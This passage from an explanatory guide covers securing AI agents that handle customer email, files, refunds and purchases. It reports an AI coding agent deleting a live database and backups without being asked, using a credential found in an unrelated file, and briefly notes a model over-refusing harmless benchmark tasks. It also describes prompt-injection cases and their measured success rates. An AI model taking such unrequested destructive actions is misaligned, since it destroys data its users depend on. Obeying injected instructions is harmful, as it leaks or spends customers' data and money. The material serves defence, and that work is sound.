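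NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations for companies and for consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems and instructions for building them. Consumer agents are harder to handle because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. In mid-November, the project's status was still "Soliciting Comments" on its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.

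A firm that launches before the guide appears can use several of the standards NIST names. OAuth provides limited tokens, DPoP ties them to a key, and SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs their own identities, lets a proxy verify which agent is calling. The firm still has to write the rule that links each session to one customer, because that rule depends on the firm's own records.

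## Limiting what the agent may do with email and files

An agent whose session covers only customer 12 can still do harm with her data. If it may send to any address, a hijacked agent can email her contract to a stranger, and an agent that has misunderstood its task can delete mail it should answer. Neither the sandbox nor the credential proxy stops such requests, so the firm has to limit which messages the agent may send, to whom, and what it may change or delete.

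### A fixed check on every tool call

The general remedy is to control access on every tool call with an ordinary program that applies fixed rules before the call runs. According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse, Johnson and their colleagues consider default-deny for both tool calls and network connections the most critical pattern in agent security. They name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as engines that can run such rules at scale.

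A rule for the support agent's replies might look like this:

```
permit send_reply if
    to            is the session customer's address on record
    cc and bcc    are empty
    thread        is the one that opened the session
    attachments   all come from the session customer's folder
    format        is plain text
refuse every other attempt to send
```

The model can't change the values that the program compares against, because they come from the session. If hidden text tells the agent to attach customer 13's contract and copy in an outside address, the model may produce that tool call, but the program will refuse it on both counts. The last condition exists because a formatted email can include an image stored on an attacker's server. When the customer opens the email, her mail program may request the image, and the URL it requests can contain her data.

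Default-deny also blocks tools that nobody thought about, such as the browser commands missing from Every's list of blocked tools. If Every had listed permitted tools instead, omitting those commands would at worst have blocked a harmless action, and somebody would have complained.

The proxy that attaches the credentials is a natural place to run the check. The check can't detect false statements in a reply, so an email promising customer 12 a discount that doesn't exist would still meet every condition in the rule.

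### Four levels of email permission

Mail providers' scopes limit some of what an agent may do, but they don't match the levels of access a firm would want. The table compares Gmail's scopes with those of Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to access Microsoft's mail service. Providers revise their scopes, so a team should check the current list.

| What the agent may do | Gmail scope | Microsoft Graph permission | If someone hijacks the agent |
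|---|---|---|---|
| Read | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read | It can search all stored mail |
| Write drafts | gmail.compose, which also permits sending | Mail.ReadWrite, which also permits reading and deleting | Staff may send a harmful draft without reading it closely |
| Send to known recipients | None | None | It can mislead those recipients |
| Send to anyone | gmail.send | Mail.Send | It can send anything it has read to any address |

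Even read-only access exposes the whole mailbox to any other tool that can send data out. If the agent may only write drafts, a person still decides what to send. With Gmail, the firm has to enforce this limit itself by having the proxy accept requests to save a draft and refuse requests to send one. With Microsoft, the token can't send mail, but it can delete stored mail, so the proxy has to refuse deletions.

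Neither provider has a scope for sending only to known recipients, so this level depends on the firm's own rule. "Known" has to mean the customer in the current session, because all 500 customers are in the address book and a rule that accepted any of them would let the agent send one customer's contract to another. The agent also must not be able to change the address on record, or an attacker would ask it to change the address before asking it to send anything.

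Two other permissions are easy to grant by accident. A token that can change mailbox settings may be able to add a rule that forwards future mail to someone else. When a program uses Microsoft's mail service without a signed-in user, its permission covers every mailbox in the company unless an administrator restricts it.

The support agent needs very few permissions. The intake program fetches the mail, so the agent doesn't need permission to read the mailbox. The proxy holds a send-only token and applies the rule above.

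Every bars its agent, Claudie, from sending email because a single message could leak a client database. Claudie can receive and sort mail but can't open links in it. Three layers block sending: the agent's instructions forbid it, the harness blocks the mail tool, and a hook examines each shell command before it runs. The hook is a short script that checks for the mail program's send, reply and forward commands, including ones chained to other commands. It also applies to administrators, and Agarwal writes that the only way around it is to edit a settings file on the machine by hand.

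That last claim is probably too strong, because the hook matches the text of a command and might miss a script that contacts the mail service another way. A token without permission to send would block the script too. Every accepts that it loses some business value through the ban. A support desk can't adopt the same ban, since its agent exists to answer customers.

### Why a readable inbox opens other accounts

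Many online services treat control of an email address as proof of identity. Anyone can type an address into a "forgot password" page, and the service sends a link or code to that address. Whoever reads the message can set a new password.

Suppose the firm opened its account with a survey service using the support address. An attacker who is also a customer requests a password reset for that account, then emails the support desk to ask for "the verification code you just received". An agent that can search the inbox may find the code and include it in its reply. The reply meets every condition in the sample rule, because it goes to the customer's address on record, in the right thread, with no attachments. The attacker can then take over the survey account, and might be able to take over the firm's payment service account too if it uses the same address.

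The firm therefore has to keep such messages away from the model. The intake program opens a session only for mail from a verified customer, so a reset message from another company never reaches the agent. The firm should also register its accounts under an address that no agent can read, and require a second proof of identity that doesn't arrive by email. Every's block on opening links also prevents an injected instruction from making the agent follow the reset link itself.

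### Filtering files before the search

The file service already opens only the verified customer's 40 files. A search tool needs the same limit, applied before the search rather than after it. Suppose the agent searches all 20,000 files for "notice period", takes the 20 closest matches and then discards those that belong to other customers. Contracts resemble each other, and if every customer's files match equally well, on average only 0.04 of the 20 results will belong to customer 12. The search will nearly always return nothing, which tempts developers to loosen the filter. If the tool searches only her 40 files, it finds her contract and has no other customers' files to discard.

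File names need the same treatment, because a name such as "termination notice" reveals a secret even if nobody opens the file. Every's staff browse the agent's files through a web page that identifies who is connecting and leaves restricted folders out of the listing.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also recommend filters that remove personal data from what the agent sends. These would help if staff had saved a passport scan in the wrong customer's folder, a mistake that no access rule would catch.

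### The PocketOS deletion

Limiting what an agent can read doesn't protect files from deletion. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Crane, the company's founder, reported the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

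The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, it found that two credentials did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation.

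The volume held the live database. Railway kept the customer's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is good evidence that the rules were in the agent's context and did not stop it, but weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because it wrote the explanation afterwards.

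Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing had warned him how much access this one gave. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious, and this token covered the whole account. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit only where a token works, not which operations it permits, so a token for changing the live site's domains could presumably still have deleted the live database.

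Railway was able to restore the data because it keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had only made these backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane had publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so it seems to have taken most of the two days to find out that the data could be recovered.

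The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, though reports differ on the date. Crane, posting on Saturday 25 April, wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon" and called 23 April the day before it. The AI Incident Database and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also give the 24th. A news report archived as *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Leib implies that the deletion happened on that Saturday. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists the incident under 27 April and omits the recovery.

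### Making deletion recoverable

Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway kept data recoverable for 48 hours when a customer deleted a volume through its website, but not when the deletion came through the programming interface that agents and scripts use. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer who had lost a volume through that interface asked for help in the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After PocketOS, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and to the backups. A firm that relies on delayed deletion should test it through the interface its agent will use.

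The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes somebody to notice the deletion. Under a 48-hour rule, data deleted on a Friday afternoon, as at PocketOS, would be gone by Sunday afternoon. Crane was watching, but a support firm that works Monday to Friday would find out too late. Thirty days would be safer, though when customers ask the firm to erase their data, it would have to tell them that copies remain for a month.

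Delayed deletion protects only against the kind of deletion it was built for. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped the contents of a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because Railway's snapshot protected against the deletion of a whole volume. Similarly, delayed deletion doesn't help when an agent overwrites a contract with an empty page, because the file is never deleted.

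Versioning lets staff recover a file that a hijacked agent has overwritten, because the file store keeps the old copy whenever a program saves a new one. The agent's credential must not allow it to remove old versions, or the agent could overwrite a file and then delete its history.

Backups allow recovery from damage that the other measures fail to prevent. Rittenhouse and colleagues recommend backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials cannot access. For the support firm, that means a separate account whose login neither the harness nor the proxy holds. With nightly backups, the firm could lose at most a day's work, or about 200 emails.

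An agent in a test environment should also be unable to reach live data. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit, another maker of coding tools, began automatically separating its customers' test and live databases after its agent deleted live data in July 2025. PocketOS also had a staging environment, but the token in the file worked in both the staging and live environments.

The support agent never needs to delete a customer's file, so the policy check can refuse every such request. Staff who want the agent to tidy the inbox can let it archive messages. Gmail's gmail.modify scope lets a program move mail to the bin, where it stays for 30 days, but not delete it permanently.

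### When a person should approve

Some requests are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. For example, a customer may ask the firm to send her contract to her new accountant, whose address is not on record. The usual solution is to ask a member of staff for approval, but people approve nearly everything. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but the same users also grew less attentive as the requests kept coming.

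Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. This approach requires someone who is watching the agent and can recognise trouble, and the support desk has no such person.

Anthropic has since given Claude Code an automatic reviewer, called auto mode, that approves safer actions without asking the user. It catches about 83 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. If an agent attempted ten such actions in a month and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.83^10, or 84 percent. The reviewer is therefore useful for mistakes the firm can reverse, but it is not enough to protect a database with no backup. The 83 percent figure covers only overeager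 actions, so it doesn't measure how well the reviewer catches injected instructions.

Approval works better when requests are rare. If staff took 30 seconds over each of the 200 daily replies, they would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day clicking, and would soon stop reading. The firm should let fixed rules settle most actions and ask a person only about the few they can't settle:

| Action | Decision | Reason |
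|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer's address on record | Allow | The sample rule limits the damage |
| Archive an answered message | Allow | Staff can reverse it |
| Send a file to a new address at the customer's request | Ask | Often legitimate, but nobody can recall the email |
| Change a customer's address on record | Refuse | Staff should confirm it with the customer by phone |
| Delete a file | Refuse | The agent never needs to |

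Rittenhouse and colleagues add that a high-impact action should go to a person however confident the system is, since an agent following injected instructions may be entirely confident.

The policy program should write the request for approval from the tool call. If the model wrote it, an attacker who controlled the model could make it reassuring. For the accountant's email, the request should show the full address, a note that the address came from the customer's message and isn't on record, the complete text, and each attachment with its owner's name. For a deletion, it should give the number of items, the system they belong to, and how long staff will be able to restore them. At PocketOS, a reviewer would have learned almost nothing from a request to delete a volume identified only by a string of letters and digits, but would probably have stopped the agent if the request had described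 the volume as the live database and the deletion as irreversible.

The approval should cover that exact call and expire once the agent has used it. Otherwise the agent could get approval for one attachment and then send another. Crane suggests that services require confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or responding to a text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and one that reads the inbox can answer a confirmation email. Staff should approve actions in a separate application that the agent can't access.

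### Tracking where data came from

Rules and approvals apply to one action at a time. Other designs track data through the whole task, so that text from a stranger cannot control what the agent does. The best known, CaMeL (2025), builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to split the work between two models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). A privileged model plans the task without reading any untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

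Suppose an employee asks the agent to email customer 12 the notice period in her contract, but someone has hidden an instruction in the contract to send a copy to an outside address.

1. The privileged model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the contract. It writes a short program that opens the contract, extracts the notice period and emails it to the customer's address on record.
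2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the contract and stores the text where the privileged model can't read it.
3. The interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns the notice period.
4. The interpreter labels this answer with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the label against a policy. The customer may read her own contract, so it sends the email.

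The hidden instruction can't add a second email, because the program was complete before either model read the contract. The labels address a subtler attack, in which the injected text changes a value the program uses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an altered recipient address, which the policy check blocks. An injection can still make the quarantined model return the wrong notice period, which would give the customer a false answer.

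Agents complete fewer tasks when their plan is fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on two benchmarks in which a lead agent hands work to specialised ones. AssetOpsBench covers industrial equipment, while MultiAgentDojo includes email, files and banking. The figures below give the percentage of harmless tasks completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no data policies, so the figures show only the loss from planning without seeing the data.

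| Model | AssetOpsBench, without and with CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 → 67.0 | 69.1 → 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 → 82.1 | 86.6 → 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 → 64.3 | 78.4 → 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 → 55.4 | 76.3 → 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 → 20.5 | 27.8 → 13.4 |

With about 100 tasks in each benchmark, the margins of error are mostly between six and ten points, so GPT-5.5's loss on AssetOpsBench could be due to chance. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack. On the tasks it accepted, its score fell from 91.1 to 84.4 percent.

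Most of the lost tasks needed a step that the agent could identify only after seeing some data. An ordinary agent can add that step, but a CaMeL agent has to keep to its program. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent that couldn't find the requested data returned data for a different period or machine, and the program continued as normal.

In return, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent on GPT-4.1 and from 24.6 to 0.4 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case is less clear for the strongest models. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark the firm would give up 13 points of completed work for no measured gain. But CaMeL's protection matters most against attacks that no benchmark contains yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as proof of immunity, because adaptive attackers beat every model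 in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

The few attacks that got through CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, the lead agent put a summary of database records into its instructions to an agent that sends messages. The records contained an injection, and the second agent mistook it for part of its instructions and emailed the data to an outsider. A version called multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. No attack succeeded against it, but GPT-5.5's score on MultiAgentDojo fell further, to 66 percent. In both versions, the interpreter can miss that a value depends on untrusted data when the dependence runs through a condition in the program.

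CaMeL is hard to apply to a support desk because the privileged model can't plan a reply to an email it isn't allowed to read. The firm could instead write the plans itself, with a fixed program for each type of email. The quarantined model would sort each email into a type, such as a contract question, a billing complaint or anything else, and unusual requests would go to staff. An attacker could still get an email sorted into the wrong type, but couldn't make the agent take an action that no program contains.

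SEAGENT, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), leaves the agent more freedom. It labels every agent, tool and database and keeps a graph of how information has moved between them. A fixed policy can then block an action or ask the user, depending on the path that led to the action. Ji and colleagues report that no benchmark attack succeeded and that the agent completed as many tasks as an unprotected one. That is a much better trade-off between security and usefulness than CaMeL's, but they assume that an agent oversteps only when an attacker prompts it, and there was no attacker at PocketOS.

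Adoption of CaMeL appears to be at an early stage. The October 2026 evaluation by Peters-Gill and colleagues used research code on benchmarks and names no commercial product built on the design, although one of the team, Ilia Shumailov, helped create CaMeL and now works at AI Sequrity Company. A support firm that wanted CaMeL would probably have to build much of it itself. It would also have to document the exact format of everything its tools return, because the privileged model writes its program before seeing any of their output.

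## Limiting what the agent may spend

A payment account has no earlier version to restore, unlike a file store that keeps old copies of files an agent overwrites. Money leaves as soon as the payment service accepts the request. A cardholder can dispute a card payment through the issuing bank, but a cryptocurrency transfer normally cannot be reversed, and recovering an instant bank transfer often depends on the recipient's cooperation.

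Who bears the loss from a mistaken payment depends on whose money it was and who authorised the payment. The support agent pays refunds from the firm's own account, so the firm bears the loss and can set whatever limits it likes. If the agent bought something with a customer's card, the customer, the seller, the card issuer and the firm might disagree about who should pay for an error.

### Five rules for refunds

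The policy program that checks outgoing email can also check refunds:

```
permit refund if
    order          belongs to the session customer
    amount         is at most $200
    destination    is the card or account that paid for the order
    past refunds   on this order are zero
    day's total    including this refund is at most $2,500
send every other refund request to staff
```

The table shows what each limit does if an attacker takes over the harness and makes each of the day's 200 sessions request as much money as it can. Each session covers a different customer, who has one $600 order recent enough to refund. The payment service never refunds more than the customer paid. The firm's usual $60 refund corrects a single item on an order, such as a licence billed twice. In every row, the program still checks that the order belongs to the session customer.

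| Rules in force | Worst day | Most that one session can pay out | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer check only | $120,000 | $600 | Anyone |
| All five | $2,500 | $200 | The customer who paid |
| All except the daily cap | $40,000 | $200 | The customer who paid |
| All except the $200 cap | $2,500 | $600 | The customer who paid |
| All except one refund per order | $2,500 | $600, in three refunds | The customer who paid |
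| All except the original payment method | $2,500 | $200 | Anyone |

The daily cap does the most to limit the total. Refunds come to $1,500 on an ordinary day, so the worst day would cost only $1,000 more, although none of the $2,500 would go to customers who were owed refunds.

The $200 cap and the one-refund rule together limit what a single successful malicious email can obtain. Without the cap, a session can refund a whole $600 order in one payment, and without the one-refund rule, it can do so in three.

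The payment-method rule removes most outsiders' reason to attack, because a stranger who hijacks the agent can make it send money only to the firm's own customers. The rule doesn't change the amounts, and a dishonest customer can still profit, but the firm knows who that customer is.

These rules can fail if the program tracks spending incorrectly. Suppose the daily cap is $2,500, the program has paid out $2,400, and two requests for $100 arrive at the same moment. If it checks both before adding either to the total, it will approve both and exceed the cap. It should therefore reserve each amount against the cap before sending the payment request. A cap that resets at midnight also lets an attacker take $5,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. Applying the cap to spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

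Retries can also cause a refund to be paid twice. If the payment service pays a refund but its confirmation arrives late, the harness may try again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the service recognise a repeat. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which describes how ChatGPT passes payment details to merchants, includes one. The support firm can create one key per order and use it for every attempt, provided its payment service supports idempotency keys.

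### What the refund rules let through

A customer who falsely reports a $60 double charge can still get a $60 refund unless the program also checks the billing records. No program can check a complaint that the software didn't work as promised, so staff should decide those claims.

A patient thief could also stay below the daily cap. Ordinary refunds of $1,500 a day leave $1,000 unused, so the thief could take $30,000 over 30 days without causing any genuine refund to hit the limit. The thief would need many customers to cooperate, because each order allows only one refund of up to $200. A fault in the agent could lose the same amount without anyone's cooperation.

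Customers sometimes dispute a charge with their bank and also ask the merchant for a refund. If both succeed, the customer gets the money twice. The program should check for an open dispute before issuing a refund.

Each rule will also block some legitimate refunds. A customer may be owed the full $600, have closed the card she paid with, or find a second mistake on the same order. An attacker could use up the daily allowance, leaving none for genuine customers. Staff should therefore review blocked refunds and receive an alert when the day's total passes its usual level.

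### Payment tokens for purchases

Suppose the firm now lets the agent make purchases, and Customer 12 asks it to find and buy a barcode scanner that works with the firm's software, for at most $200. If the agent had her card number, anyone who hijacked the agent could spend up to her credit limit at any shop that accepted the card. A payment token stands in for the card and works only within set limits.

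The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe, uses a token for a single purchase. OpenAI describes the following steps:

1. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and checks out.
2. OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment provider, along with an allowance. The allowance names the merchant, the checkout session, the currency, the maximum amount and the expiry time. At present it permits only one-time use.
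3. The payment provider stores the details and returns a token.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, who charges it through the payment provider.

If the support agent used this method to buy a $150 scanner, the allowance should be the $150 checkout total, not the customer's $200 budget. A thief who stole the token could then spend at most $150, and only at that shop. Ordinary software should fill in the allowance from the checkout the customer approved, because a prompt injection could influence the merchant and the maximum if the model chose them.

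Stripe's version is the shared payment token. According to *Shared payment tokens*, the agent's operator stores the buyer's payment method with Stripe and issues a limited reference to it for one seller, who never sees the card number. The sample request in *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* sets the seller, currency, maximum amount and expiry. Stripe also accepts these tokens under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a separate Google-supported standard for shopping agents, so a firm that uses them isn't tied to OpenAI's protocol.

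Visa and Mastercard can issue tokens that work more widely. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Viraj Gupta, who heads Stripe's card products, says that when a customer authorises an agent to shop, Stripe obtains a network token from Visa or Mastercard that is limited to what the customer intended. The agent can use it at any seller that accepts agent payments and the card. This is convenient when the customer doesn't yet know which shop will have the best price, but it offers less protection against a fraudulent shop unless the customer's instructions say where to buy.

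Businesses can also limit how agents spend company money. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard introduced in June 2026. A business gives its agent a credential and sets what the agent may buy and how much it may spend, and the system enforces these limits when the agent pays. In a pilot in Singapore, an agent used the system to buy digital services.

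### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed evidence of what the user approved. Each approval is a mandate, a digital record with a cryptographic signature. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment how much they may pay and to whom. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines the procedure, which would work like this for the scanner if the customer is present:

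1. The agent puts a $150 scanner in a cart. The shop signs the checkout, which lists the item and the total.
2. The agent asks the customer's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which payment methods she has, and selects one.
3. The agent drafts the two mandates. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone alters the checkout, the hash no longer matches.
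4. A "trusted surface" shows the drafts to the customer. This is a screen run by ordinary software, since the specification forbids using a language model here. She approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this purchase and takes the payment.
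7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

Version 0.2, from April 2026, added purchases made while the customer is away. The customer signs "open" mandates that contain the agent's public key and set limits, for example one scanner for at most $200, from either of two named shops, by Friday. When the agent finds a suitable scanner, it signs the final mandates with its matching private key, and the shop and credential provider check that the purchase is within the customer's limits.

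An agent might use one open mandate to buy several scanners. The AP2 specification forbids the agent to submit a second purchase until it has received a signed rejection of the first, but AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says only that credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping purchases. A firm that uses AP2 should check whether its provider rejects them, because otherwise the protection depends on the agent's own software.

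Companies may also misread the units of a limit. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but gives an example of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company writes a $200 limit as 20000 and another reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $20,000. A test payment slightly over the intended limit would expose the mistake.

### How far the schemes have got

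Google gave the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2 is still at version 0.2, a pre-release number. Google and Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-evident record of what a user told an agent to do. Mastercard has used Verifiable Intent in a live purchase of a cup of coffee.

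| Scheme | Main limit on a payment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed terms or limits that the user approved | Version 0.2, under development at FIDO |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | One merchant, one checkout, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Published, with versions from Stripe and Worldpay |
| Visa and Mastercard network tokens | The customer's recorded intent | Stripe issues them to agents |
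| Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | Purchases and spending limits set by a business | Singapore pilot completed |

EMVCo, the technical body that manages card payment specifications, has released a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised. Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International are also trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) expects several protocols to survive and advises merchants not to wait for a winner. A firm building its own agent therefore has reason to keep spending limits in its own policy program,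 where they will still apply if the firm changes payment schemes.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key approved these exact terms and that nobody has changed them since. The signer may not be the customer, because AP2 lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after getting her consent. In that case, the signature shows only that the provider vouches for her approval.

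It also doesn't prove that the purchase is a good one. Suppose a false statement in a shop's listing convinces the agent that the $150 scanner is unsuitable, so it drafts mandates for one that costs $195. The trusted surface shows the customer the correct product, price and shop, but not the cheaper scanner. She signs, and every later check succeeds. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early security study of AP2, likewise finds that the mandates secure what the system executes but do not constrain how the agent decides.

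AP2's security guidance assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on signed limits to contain the loss. Under the customer's $200 limit, a misled agent can waste $50 by buying a more expensive scanner, or spend the whole $200 on something useless if the mandate doesn't specify the item.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive already requires a similar link, called dynamic linking, between a customer's approval and the payment. Someone paying online must normally authenticate with at least two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The customer must see the amount and the payee, and the resulting authentication code stops working if either changes.

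When the customer is present, AP2 works in much the same way, because the final Payment Mandate must name the payee and the amount. When the customer is away, she authenticates before the agent has settled on a price, and perhaps before it has chosen a shop. The European rules make some allowance for unknown totals. For example, a customer can approve a maximum amount for a seller to block on her card, as hotels do. An open mandate covering several shops and a range of prices does not clearly fit these rules.

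AP2 lets a card issuer or another party interrupt a purchase and ask the customer to authenticate using existing methods such as 3-D Secure, the system behind many banks' confirmation screens. But Worldpay, a payment processor, says that 3-D Secure is unavailable in its version of the OpenAI token procedure, so a card issuer that requires authentication might decline the payment.

Dynamic linking prevents someone from changing the payee after approval, but as with a signed mandate, the customer can still be deceived into approving a bad payment.

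### Security tests of the payment protocols

*Whispers of Wealth* tested the first version of AP2 in January 2026 and showed that an injection could change an agent's product rankings and expose user data. The test was small. According to Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, the agent had one task, buying basketball shoes, and ran it ten times on one model. The test included no comparison with harmless product text.

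Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test on AP2's unmodified sample software, version 0.2.0, with a simulated wallet service holding 51 fictional users. A dishonest merchant controlled the text of its product listings but could not change the software or forge signatures. They tried three types of attack on the inexpensive Gemini models that the sample agents use:

| What the attack changed | Trials | Success rate | Defence |
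|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | 50 | 90% | Take the user's identity from the session |
| The contents, price or payee of the cart | 50 | 56% | Compare the signed cart with the listing |
| Which genuine product the agent chose | 90 | 73.3% | Ask the user to confirm the extra cost |

The rates are approximate because there were so few trials. The 56 percent, for example, has a margin of error running from 42 to 69 percent. Louck and colleagues also refined the wording of the attacks over several rounds, and the success rate for the payment-method lookup rose from 32 to 60 and then to 90 percent. The results therefore show what a persistent attacker might achieve against the sample software, not how often such attacks happen to real shoppers.

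The support agent's credential proxy already includes the defence against the payment-method lookup.

Steering the choice of product was harder to stop, because the listing contained a false factual claim but no instruction for the model to reject. Seventeen Google models chose the more expensive product between 23.3 and 73.3 percent of the time. The rate was 41.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim or suggest another option. More expensive or capable models were not reliably safer. The weakness also appeared outside AP2. On two unrelated agent platforms, the choice changed in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials with the false claim, and in none of the trials without it.

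These tests measured the agent's choice, and no real customer decided whether to sign. A customer might have rejected some of the bad purchases at the approval screen.

AP2's limits would have blocked many of the altered carts, but the sample agent for purchases with the user present left those limits empty. Louck and colleagues applied the limits afterwards to the results of attacks on 27 models. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 payments redirected to the attacker. A ceiling set at the displayed price rejected all 534 inflated prices, but it accepted all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item because the total had not changed. Only a comparison with the original listing caught the extra items.

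Their proposed defence also asks for confirmation when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. It flagged all 68 of the successful steering attacks they checked. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product, all where the user had given no budget. There were no interruptions when the user had stated a budget, but a misled agent can then overspend up to that budget without asking, so a customer who wants a $150 scanner should not authorise $200 just to be safe. The defence also misses an inferior product sold at the same price, and it fails if users confirm without reading.

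Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined the whole system, including how agents, merchants and wallets connect. They listed 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five ways of deploying it. There was no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and staged five demonstrations that together covered all eight. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but a purpose-built system gives little idea of how common the weaknesses will be in commercial products.

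### Who pays when an agent errs

If the support agent pays a refund that the firm didn't owe, the firm loses its own money. It can ask the customer to return the money, and may have a claim against a supplier whose product failed, but the customer's bank has no reason to cover the loss.

The law is less clear on purchases an agent makes with a customer's card. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, said at a 2026 conference that credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that she welcomes the industry's work on evidence but thinks trust will eventually require new regulation. Long-standing law also covers acting for someone else, but it was written for human representatives, such as estate agents.

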